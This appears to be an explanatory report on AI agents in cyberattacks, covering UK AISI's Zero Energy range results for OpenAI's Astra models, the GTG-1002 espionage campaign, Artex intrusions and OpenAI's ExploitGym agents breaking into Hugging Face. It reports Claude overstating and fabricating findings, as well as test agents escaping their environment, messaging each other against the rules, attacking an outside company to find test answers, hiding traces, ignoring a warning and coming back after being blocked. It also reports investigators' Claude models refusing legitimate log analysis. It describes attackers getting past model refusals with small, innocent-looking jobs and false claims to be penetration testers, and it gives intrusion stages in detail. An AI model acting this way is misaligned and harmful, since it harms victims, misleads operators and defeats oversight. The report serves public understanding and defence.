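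AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, a level OpenAI had not assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It plans to test other companies' models, but until it does, nobody can tell from this range whether OpenAI is ahead. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the move from 3 in 10 to 12 in 12 understates the progress by an unknown amount.

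### Research in the middle of an attack

AISI was most surprised by how the two Astra models got through Zero Energy. In AISI's earlier ranges, models had mainly recognised known kinds of weakness and applied known techniques. Zorz reports that in Zero Energy the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they had learned from different systems, and when existing tools did not work, they repaired them or wrote new ones. The work drew on cryptography, operating system internals and communication protocols.

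An intruder who knows only standard techniques has nothing left to try once the defenders have blocked them all, but one who can do research, for example by studying a copy of the software the defenders use, may find an unexpected way in even if they have followed the usual advice.

This behaviour also addresses a weakness that Irregular found in the models of late 2025, which were poor at choosing what to try next. A model that designs an experiment has to choose a possibility to test, decide in advance what each result would mean, and remember the answer. No model can take 73 million tokens into account at once, so the agents must have kept useful notes or repeatedly rediscovered the same information.

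AISI says that it had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before, and takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. But the earlier ranges contained planted paths and weak defences, so even a model capable of original research would not have needed to do any. A better comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same network. OpenAI released that model in July, so the ability to solve Zero Energy within AISI's limits seems to have appeared in about four months.

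### A better starting position than AISI intended

AISI meant the agents to start outside the protected part of the network, so that they would first have to break into an outward-facing machine and use it to reach the internal systems. An error in the router's configuration let them skip these steps. According to Zorz, the models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so directly reach protected services and the servers that manage the domains.

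The agents still had no passwords, but AISI says they were in effect starting from "assumed compromise", a common arrangement in security tests in which the attacker already has a foothold. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about initial access. The agent also started with access to the network in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, so none of these three ranges shows that a model can get into a company from the internet and then carry out the rest of the intrusion.

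This is a serious limitation for judging whether AI can run an intrusion from the beginning. It matters less for estimating the danger, because a criminal could buy access from another group and have an AI agent do the rest.

The error also makes it harder to judge how strong the network's other protections were. Without it, the models might still have broken into the outward-facing machines and reached the goal in every run, or that first step might have stopped some of them. The next version of Zero Energy will separately test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold inside, according to Thesis9.

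### Nobody to respond

AISI said in April it planned to use ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has neither, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access after defenders noticed them.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much a response team might change the results. It assumes that defenders have the same chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, and that the intrusion ends as soon as they do. The table gives the chance that a run finishes before defenders notice it. The three run lengths are those of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest and median runs, and GPT-6 Astra's median run.

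| Time defenders take to notice half of intruders | 5.3-hour run | 15.4-hour run | 42.6-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 99% | 97% | 92% |
| 1 day | 86% | 64% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 7% | 0.06% |

The first row uses the median time to notice an intruder from Mandiant's investigations. Defenders that slow would hardly ever interrupt either model. Defenders who notice half of intruders within a day would stop GPT-6 Astra in most cases but GPT-6.2 Astra in only about a third. Defenders who notice half within four hours would usually stop both.

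It isn't clear which row would apply to these agents. Mandiant's figure comes from past intrusions, in which many attackers tried to stay hidden. The agents in Zero Energy had no reason to hide, and experiments on live services may produce errors and unusual traffic that a security team would notice quickly. An agent told to avoid detection might be much harder to spot, but it would probably take longer. Zero Energy did not test that trade-off.

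### Other missing protections

AISI also turned off virtualization-based security, a group of Windows security features, because it did not work well on the range's computers, which ran as virtual machines inside other virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which keeps stored login secrets in memory that other programs can't normally read, even with administrator rights. Turning it off could matter a good deal, because the agents' goal was a login secret and intruders commonly use such secrets to move between machines. A company that had designed its network as carefully as AISI did would probably have left these features on.

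The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026, so the machines lacked at least ten weeks of fixes by the time AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The models may therefore have been able to use vulnerabilities that a fully updated network would not have had, though many real organisations are also slow to install updates. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the new fixes and work backwards from them to the vulnerabilities.

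Zero Energy had no cloud services, whereas most organisations now rely on outside providers for sign-in and security tools. This makes the comparison with real companies less certain, but it does not clearly favour the attacker. An agent might break into a typical company more easily, because employees, forgotten servers and old accounts offer more ways in, but then spend much longer looking for what it wanted, because the network would be larger.

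The goal was also narrow. A run ended once the agent recovered the administrator's scrambled password, so the agent never had to steal research or disrupt the company's work. An intruder with administrator rights would face fewer technical barriers in those remaining stages, but defenders would have another chance to notice the intrusion.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for what the models can do in this range. A better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But even success in every run on the range does not set a minimum success rate against a well-run company's real network, which might have the protections that Zero Energy lacked and people to respond to alerts.

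### Tests without safeguards

AISI tested all three models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on help with high-risk security tasks. Only approved security users can get a version that refuses less, and OpenAI still monitors their use.

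These restrictions reduce the number of people who could repeat the results, but the Zero Energy tests did not cover how hard they are to get around. They also apply only to OpenAI's products, so they won't help if another developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

### A second test of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, another evaluator, also found a large though less abrupt improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a suite of tests in which a model has to achieve a security objective against current commercial software and hardware. Like Zero Energy, the suite has no planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

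The newer model did about two and a half times as well as the older one on FrontierCyber, while on Zero Energy the older model failed completely and the newer one succeeded completely. These results are compatible because moderate improvements at each step multiply over a long chain. The agents in Zero Energy could also choose their own route, so they did not have to defeat every protection they met.

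Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be, and neither model solved any in the hardest group, Elite. GPT-6 Astra thus took over AISI's whole network in every completed run but failed against some individual products. An intruder can often go around a product it can't break, so strong products protect a network only if they cover every route to what the intruder wants.

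## What have real attackers done with AI agents?

Attackers have used AI agents at every stage of real intrusions, from reconnaissance to data theft. A group of spies was doing so by September 2025, and a free tool called Artex, released in summer 2026, has since made similar methods available to criminals with little technical skill. In the case with the clearest record of who did what, people still chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps. The evidence is patchier than the results from cyber ranges, because most of it comes from companies that sell AI or security products, and victims rarely publish details.

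### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" and estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work in the attacks.

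The attackers built a harness that broke each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The harness also recorded progress and moved the attack from one stage to the next. Most of the tools it used were free and widely available. The group focused its own engineering on connecting those tools to the model rather than developing new exploits or malware.

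Small jobs also made it easier to deceive the model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. This worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity led Anthropic to detect them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

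### What Claude did and what people decided

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose a target and entered it into the harness, while Claude did very little.

In the second phase, Claude carried out reconnaissance against several targets at once, with almost no human help. It catalogued their systems, studied how they authenticated users and looked for possible vulnerabilities. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems.

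In the third phase, Claude looked for a way in. In Anthropic's example, Claude first found a vulnerability, wrote an exploit for it, confirmed that the exploit worked and reported the result. A person read the report and decided to go ahead. Claude then used the exploit to establish a foothold and began exploring the internal network.

The fourth phase covered credential access and lateral movement. Claude collected passwords and other login credentials, tried them on internal systems and worked out which accounts gave access to which machines. People reviewed these credentials, authorised their use and approved access to especially sensitive systems.

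Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, collection. In one case it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, found the accounts with the most privileges and created a new account so that the attackers could return. It then downloaded the data and sorted it by intelligence value. A person made the final decision about what to take.

The sixth phase was documentation, though Claude kept notes throughout. The notes listed the systems it had found, the credentials it held and the progress of each attack, so the operators could resume from the same point after a break of several days. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

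The people involved spent little time on each target. In Anthropic's example of the third phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the database example, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, people account for 4–5% of the working time.

Anthropic's report describes at least four kinds of human decision in each campaign: choosing the target, approving the exploit, approving the use of stolen credentials and deciding what to take. It does not give the number of decisions, but even if they took 40 minutes per target, one person could make them for 30 targets in 20 hours. The campaign therefore needed some human judgement for each target, but far less labour than an operation like Night Dragon.

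### Fabricated results

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some false results are easier to catch than others. An agent can quickly check a password by trying it on a machine. Testing whether a document is secret or valuable is much harder, and an operator may need to know the subject to judge it. Fabricated results should therefore hinder spies more than ransomware groups, who can see whether a victim's files are encrypted.

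The problem may also have eased since 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run, which it could not have done without catching most of its own errors. But the goal of that test was easy to verify, so the result is little evidence of whether a newer model would exaggerate the importance of stolen documents.

### Reasons to doubt Anthropic's account

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account, because its report names no victims and lists no internet addresses, files or other traces that defenders could look for in their own records. MITRE has added the campaign to its public catalogue, but nearly every line of the entry relies on one source, so it is not independent confirmation. MITRE describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". Anthropic attributes the group more firmly to the Chinese state, but does not publish its evidence for this.

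The figure of 80–90% is uncertain too. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests but does not say how it weighed different kinds of work. It could see only what happened in Claude, so its estimate would miss any work the operators did with other tools. Building the harness probably doesn't count as tactical work, so it may be missing too. On the other hand, people's share of the time in the two timed examples is well below the 10–20% Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Perhaps the 10–20% includes time people spent checking Claude's results.

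Anthropic also argues that the operation's pace, several actions per second at its peak, proves the AI was working autonomously. A person could not have typed commands that fast. But ordinary scanning software also sends many requests per second, so speed alone can't show whether a model or a person chose what to do next.

Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a later intrusion run with an AI attack tool called CyberStrikeAI. The victim's cloud service recorded 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, or about 400 per second. No language model makes 56 separate decisions that quickly, so software must have sent the requests as a batch. The whole intrusion involved eight identities in four cloud accounts and lasted 16 days, so it was slow overall despite its fast bursts.

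Anthropic has a commercial interest in publicising the attacks, since its report recommends using Claude for defence. It also had a reason not to disclose them, because attackers had tricked its product into spying for them. Its best-supported claim is that somebody used Claude Code for much of the hands-on work in real intrusions, since the company could see that work directly. Its claims about exactly how much of the work Claude did and who the attackers were rest on inferences that nobody outside the company has been able to test.

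Whatever the exact share, the campaign went further than an earlier one Anthropic identified in June 2025, in which the attackers entered through compromised remote-access connections and people directed the operation throughout.

### Artex

Since July 2026, attackers have been able to download a harness called Artex instead of building their own, as GTG-1002 had to. Artex is an open-source agent framework for penetration testing. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the user describes a goal in ordinary language, and several specialised agents turn it into commands and carry them out. Artex has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one from another company.

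Most attackers connect Artex to DeepSeek's Flash models, according to the FBI. These are cheap and fairly capable, and the FBI found no sign that they refuse requests presented as penetration testing. Artex also works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, so an attacker who meets resistance from one model can switch to another. This limits the protection offered by any single company's safeguards, such as Anthropic's ban on GTG-1002's accounts.

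The developer of Artex, who uses the name Autumn-27, said the tool was for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Before the withdrawal, other people had already made copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition also exists. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, but the count also misses any behind firewalls.

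The FBI says that attackers have used Artex since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other sectors. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers this fast can gain that access before otherwise capable defenders notice them. For example, if defenders notice half of all intruders within four hours, and the chance of noticing a still-undetected intruder is the same every hour, about 59% of intruders would still be unnoticed after three hours.

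The three-hour figure describes the fastest cases, and the FBI doesn't say how many there were or what the typical time was. Privileged access is also only a middle stage of an intrusion, and an intruder who starts with a valid password or an exposed administrative system may need very few steps to reach it.

Groups with different aims use Artex. Greig reports that Microsoft found Chinese state-backed attackers using it against ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT systems. The FBI says the compromise led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 downstream customers, but does not say how many succeeded. Amazon found other groups using Artex to steal credentials for AI services. They used the stolen access to run the models that searched for more credentials, so their victims paid most of the small cost of running the agent.

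People have also blamed Artex for problems with no known link to it. The FBI's alert came out during a series of US outages that affected Microsoft 365, air traffic and banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the outages to Artex, and officials had not said that any of them were cyberattacks.

### The South Korean banks

The attacks on South Korean financial companies in September and October 2026 are among the better documented uses of Artex, because the attacker left files exposed. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike traced all the attacks to one internet address, which hosted a copy of Artex and an unprotected folder. Files in that folder led CrowdStrike to a second server, which held records of the attacker's AI sessions and Artex's settings.

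The attacker used Artex mainly to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. The attacker got into one bank through a service that loan brokers used to check on applications, and into another through a system that supported employees working on mobile devices. Peripheral systems like these tend to get less attention than a bank's main website, and the FBI says Artex is especially good at finding them. An agent can check hundreds of neglected systems that a human attacker might not consider worth the time.

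A person wrote the AI's instructions for carrying out the tests. The attacker also asked for help finding Korean Telegram groups where stolen data was for sale. Coker says this request went to Claude, but also reports that the attacker ran other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, inside Claude Code. Since Claude Code is a harness that can run different companies' models, finding it on an attacker's machine doesn't prove that a Claude model did the work.

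Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. Together these would account for nearly all of the roughly 67,000 victims the FBI counts in South Korea. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Personal details in one session point to a possible suspect, but CrowdStrike can't confirm the link, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026).

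If one person ran the campaign, breaching several banks in about two weeks would be a good example of the labour saving that Murphy and Stone expected. But the evidence doesn't show how much the attacker had to steer Artex or how skilled they were. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports CrowdStrike's view that poor defences were also to blame. A skilled person working by hand might have broken into the same systems, though probably fewer of them in the same time.

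### An Artex intrusion from entry to control

*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), from the cloud security company Wiz, gives the fullest public account of what happens after an Artex user breaks into a system. It describes a campaign that Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester and links, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November 2026.

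The operator tried many ways in at once, including stolen credentials, publicly readable storage, and website sign-up and password-reset pages. Many attempts failed. Almost every request came from a different internet address, with more than 220 addresses used against a single target, so blocking addresses did little to stop the attempts.

One attempt succeeded because the operator had stolen credentials for a company's code storage. The intruder moved from the private code to the automated system that builds the company's software. The company's cloud service trusted that system, so the intruder could use it to enter the cloud and collect passwords and other secrets. The intruder copied these out, along with the code.

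Meanwhile, the same operator used another stolen credential, which had more permissions than it should have, to attack the machines that ran the company's applications. The operator used it to collect more credentials from one machine, and one of these led to administrator control of the whole group. The intrusion included initial access, credential access, lateral movement, privilege escalation and theft, across two parallel lines of attack.

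The intrusion Wiz reported also fits a pattern described in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The FBI says such attacks quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. In the case Wiz reported, no single mistake gave the intruder control of the whole system. The intruder had to recognise what each new credential could reach, an ability that tests of single exploits don't measure.

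McCarthy and Ramati could tell that an agent framework was involved because the names of things it created contained the word "pentest" and a rising task number. These names are good evidence that Artex or something like it carried out the actions, but they don't show whether the operator watched, approved each stage or left it to run unattended.

Attacks of this kind have reportedly increased sharply. Wiz had linked nine incidents by the end of October, and vendors disclosed another 20 related ones over the following three weeks. Requests to Wiz's incident-response team tripled. Some of the increase may reflect earlier intrusions that were discovered late, or companies that had only just learned what to look for. Artex has hundreds of modified versions and many unrelated users, so the incidents do not belong to a single campaign.

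### An attack without a human?

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks with several agents. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that the hackers used a system Google calls exploit_agent, which worked quickly but left plenty of traces.

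Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the agent attacked vulnerabilities that already had fixes, without human input. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, approved each exploit beforehand. Organisations that have not installed a published fix can still be attacked, so a group with many targets has good reason to automate exploitation.

A "fully automated" attack may still cover only part of an intrusion. For example, an agent may write and launch exploits by itself while a person does the work inside the network. Google's claim is therefore compatible with Anthropic's earlier description of GTG-1002 as the first documented attack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. The AI in GTG-1002 covered more of the attack chain, but people approved key steps, whereas Google's claim is about the absence of people.

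### The European Commission

On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on its systems. It confirmed the attack four weeks later, after press reports. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, separates what the Commission said from what the news outlet Politico reported.

The Commission confirmed that the attackers used a publicly available AI tool, and its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign". He did not name the tool or give a motive. The Commission said it had taken several services offline as a precaution and notified affected individuals. Regnier said investigators knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly. Some headlines shortened this, and *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted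 Services* (Arghire, 2026) reports no evidence of a data breach. A smaller breach remains possible, given the Commission's narrower wording and its notices to individuals.

Politico reported that the tool was Artex, citing a finding by CERT-EU, the team that handles cyber incidents for EU institutions. The attack also reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. It isn't clear how much of the disruption came from the attackers and how much from the Commission's decision to take services offline.

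Almost nothing is public about what the AI did. It may have found the way in and left the rest to a person, or it may have worked through the network by itself. It may also have failed to get far before the Commission responded. Even if the Commission confirmed that the tool was Artex, that would not show how much the AI did, since an operator can use Artex for a single scan or a whole intrusion. The model behind the tool and the attackers' identity and goals are also unknown. The case is good evidence that attackers are using these tools against major public institutions, but very weak evidence about how autonomously the tools operate.

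### A rise in attacks, but no new weaknesses

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. The agency did not quantify the rise. It named Artex as the most prominent framework and listed five others.

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the agents ran tools that a typical attacker already had. The agency attributes the rise to agents' speed, persistence and low running costs on open models. Agents search exhaustively and adjust immediately after a failure, so they can find in minutes a forgotten login key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

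This may explain why, by early November, experts had not seen exploitation rise along with the number of vulnerabilities AI was finding. Attackers using agents mostly don't need the new ones, because so many organisations have old vulnerabilities, exposed keys and badly protected accounts. AI-assisted attacks can therefore increase even if attackers exploit only a small share of the new vulnerabilities.

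Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that, according to the NCSC, some attacks caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for further activity by agents or people. In at least some cases, then, AI may be searching many networks for a way in and leaving the work inside them to humans. That division makes sense for a criminal group with only a few skilled members, because they can limit their work to networks that an agent has already broken into.

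Like Wiz and Google, the NCSC describes the attacks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. Some frameworks label their own traffic, which makes their attacks easy to count. An attacker who removes the labels and slows the agent down may look like any other intruder, so the recorded attacks are probably weighted towards careless ones.

Attackers in 2026 also use less advanced methods than the Astra models did in Zero Energy. Most Artex users run cheaper models against familiar weaknesses, and apparently succeed often enough that they have little reason to pay for better ones. If a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra became available without safeguards, fixing familiar weaknesses would protect organisations less than it does now.

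### How the cases compare

The table sets out how much of the attack chain the AI ran in each case and the basis for saying so.

| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Most hands-on work, from reconnaissance to collection | Chose targets, approved exploits, use of credentials and theft | Anthropic's own records of Claude's activity, with no outside check |
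| South Korean banks, 2026 | Found vulnerabilities and broke into services | Wrote instructions and sought buyers; other decisions unclear | The attacker's exposed files, as Coker reports |
| ARTEX-Harvester, 2026 | Left traces from entry to administrator control | Unclear | Traces at the victim, which McCarthy and Ramati analysed |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Wrote and launched exploits | Reportedly nothing during the attack | Google's findings, as Otto and Markovic report |
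| European Commission, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Official confirmation of an AI tool; Martin relays Politico's report that it was Artex |

GTG-1002 is the oldest of these cases and still the only one with a detailed account of what humans and the AI did at each stage. The newer cases have stronger physical evidence in some respects, but that evidence mostly shows which actions took place. None of them publicly documents an AI agent going from a target's name to stolen data without a human making a decision in between.

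A fully autonomous intrusion may already have happened without anyone recognizing it. In a victim's records, a command usually looks the same whether an agent chose it alone or a person approved it first. To tell the difference, investigators need evidence from the attacker's side, either from the company that runs the model or from files the attacker left unprotected. Neither source is available if the attacker runs an open model on their own hardware and secures their server.

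## What happened when AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Both companies had records of the intrusion and published accounts of it, so it is documented from both the attacker's side and the victim's.

### From a test to an intrusion

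OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a stronger research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. It had also trained the research model to be highly persistent. Agents working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in them were among the unsolved 198. The agents worked out that Hugging Face might store the solutions and decided to look for them. On 8 July, agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet.

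Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident together. METR counted 1,206 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages, and over 700 agents taking part in the attack on Hugging Face (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

### The stages inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from logs. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), divides the attack into two stages. The agents first took over a machine outside both companies, then used it to break into Hugging Face. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 9 to 13 July.

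The base was a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. Modal's own platform was not at fault (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

The table shows how quickly the agents moved after that. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face and the others from OpenAI.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the first leak |
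|---|---|---|
| Agents find 14 working user credentials in a public dataset | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 hours before |
| A live Hugging Face machine leaks its internal settings | 11 July, 04:38 | 0 |
| Agents run their first command on a live machine | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 hours |
| Agents find a key to private source code | 11 July, 19:32 | 15 hours |
| Agents gain administrator-level access to a cluster | Around midnight | 19 hours |
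| Agents copy a large private test file to OpenAI's systems | 12 July, 17:28 | 37 hours |
| Agents download private source code | 13 July, 00:50 | 44 hours |
| Last recorded action | 13 July, 14:14 | 58 hours |

Initial access took the longest of the early stages. Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that users upload, and the agents uploaded datasets designed to abuse that system. The first datasets exposed files on a machine, including passwords and other secrets. About 11 hours later, a different method let the agents run commands, which gave them a foothold.

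They then set up command and control through public websites, including a public dataset on Hugging Face. A small program on each compromised machine checked for new instructions every five seconds, about as often as the Night Dragon malware did. The agents eventually ran code on 41 machines.

The agents escalated their privileges to full control of at least one machine, then moved laterally, using credentials they found there to enter clusters, which are groups of machines a company manages together. OpenAI says they went from running code in one place to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts an important step earlier, at 22:43 on 11 July, when one stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several clusters. Somebody had mistakenly given the credential's account far more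 rights than it needed.

The agents obtained the data they were after on 12 July, about a day after their first command. Hugging Face says they accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the challenges and solutions of ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym. They went further, joining the company's private network, downloading four private code repositories and getting into its internal messaging platform. They also altered a private repository and triggered an automated process that runs when code changes, but the change never reached a release.

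Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. According to noze, the agents read an internal database, but network records rule out bulk copying. Forlini reports that the agents only simulated destructive commands on Hugging Face's cloud services.

### How Hugging Face noticed and investigated

Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the intrusion, noze reports, but nothing combined the alerts or gave them a high enough severity rating. The control channel also ran through well-known public websites, which security tools are unlikely to flag.

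A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the agents' intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, probably on Monday, about two days after the first leak. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

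Two days is quick compared with the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations, but it was too slow to protect the test solutions and probably too slow to protect the source code.

The investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. They first asked Anthropic's Claude models for help, but the models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. So the investigators used GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic.

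The investigators also recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine they had used as a base. Even so, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were when Hugging Face announced the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to the ExploitGym agents. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

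### What a real network adds

Unlike the agents in AISI's ranges, the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in from the internet before completing the rest of the intrusion. They also encountered conditions that ranges mostly leave out, such as credentials that unrelated people had left in public, configuration mistakes that had accumulated over years, and a security team that eventually removed them.

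OpenAI's agents chose the target themselves. They were looking for answers to a test, guessed who might have them, and worked out how to reach them. In a range, the designers tell the agent what to attack, and in the GTG-1002 campaign people picked each victim. No person approved the agents' use of exploits or stolen credentials, or their removal of data. No criminal or espionage case is known to have gone that far without human involvement.

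The intrusion also gives a rough idea of how much noise an attacker can make without being stopped. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini. About 12,700 of them came on or after 11 July, though many took place on machines that Hugging Face couldn't monitor. If only a tenth of those 12,700 had touched Hugging Face's systems, and each had carried a 1% chance of triggering an effective response, as in the earlier example, the agents would have had about three chances in a million of avoiding one throughout. The real chance per action must have been far lower than 1%, at least that weekend.

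Failed attempts mattered less because the agents shared what worked. When one agent found a working credential or method, it posted it for the others, who could start from there. At Hugging Face, a step therefore needed to work only once, for any of several hundred agents, as long as the others could reuse the result. This differs from the probability model of a chain, in which a single intruder must succeed at every step.

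### Unreleased and unguarded models

The case doesn't show that someone with an ordinary OpenAI account could have done the same. The research model did most of the work, and no customer has ever had access to it. OpenAI has since shut it down.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which is commercially available, played a smaller part, even without its usual safeguards. One GPT-5.6 agent reproduced a method of running commands on a Hugging Face machine but failed to read more of the cluster's secrets. This fits the model's later failure to solve Zero Energy. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the two models may have had different numbers of attempts.

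OpenAI also tested the instructions and harness it normally uses for Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, they reduced attacks on systems outside the test to less than 1% of their previous rate. This result is reassuring about accidents, but it is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker with an unguarded model would write different instructions.

The case also doesn't show what a single agent could do, since hundreds took part. It is also unclear how well the agents could have hidden. They were not on an espionage mission, but Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public evidence, found that agents tried to remove traces of their work. It also found that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face.

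Hugging Face may also have been an unusually exposed target. Its business depends on processing files from strangers, which gave the agents a way in that they would not have at many companies.

### A leap in ability or a failure of isolation?

Security experts and AI researchers disagree about what the incident means. OpenAI calls it a critical shift and the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. One of the outside investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt that better security controls alone can prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

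Several facts support this view. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with leaked credentials across several organisations. They were also hard to stop. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over a service in its research network. OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they had used, but within two days of the rebuild, agents were back on the internet by another route.

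By contrast, Horatau (2026) calls the incident a "major security operational failure" in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He argues that OpenAI put a model trained to find vulnerabilities into an environment that was never designed to hold hostile code. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, likewise describes OpenAI's case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*.

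Agents that were supposed to be isolated could all write to the same service, so they could start exchanging messages without an exploit. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI's staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July without recognising the importance of the agents' messages. It did not link its models to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after the intrusion ended.

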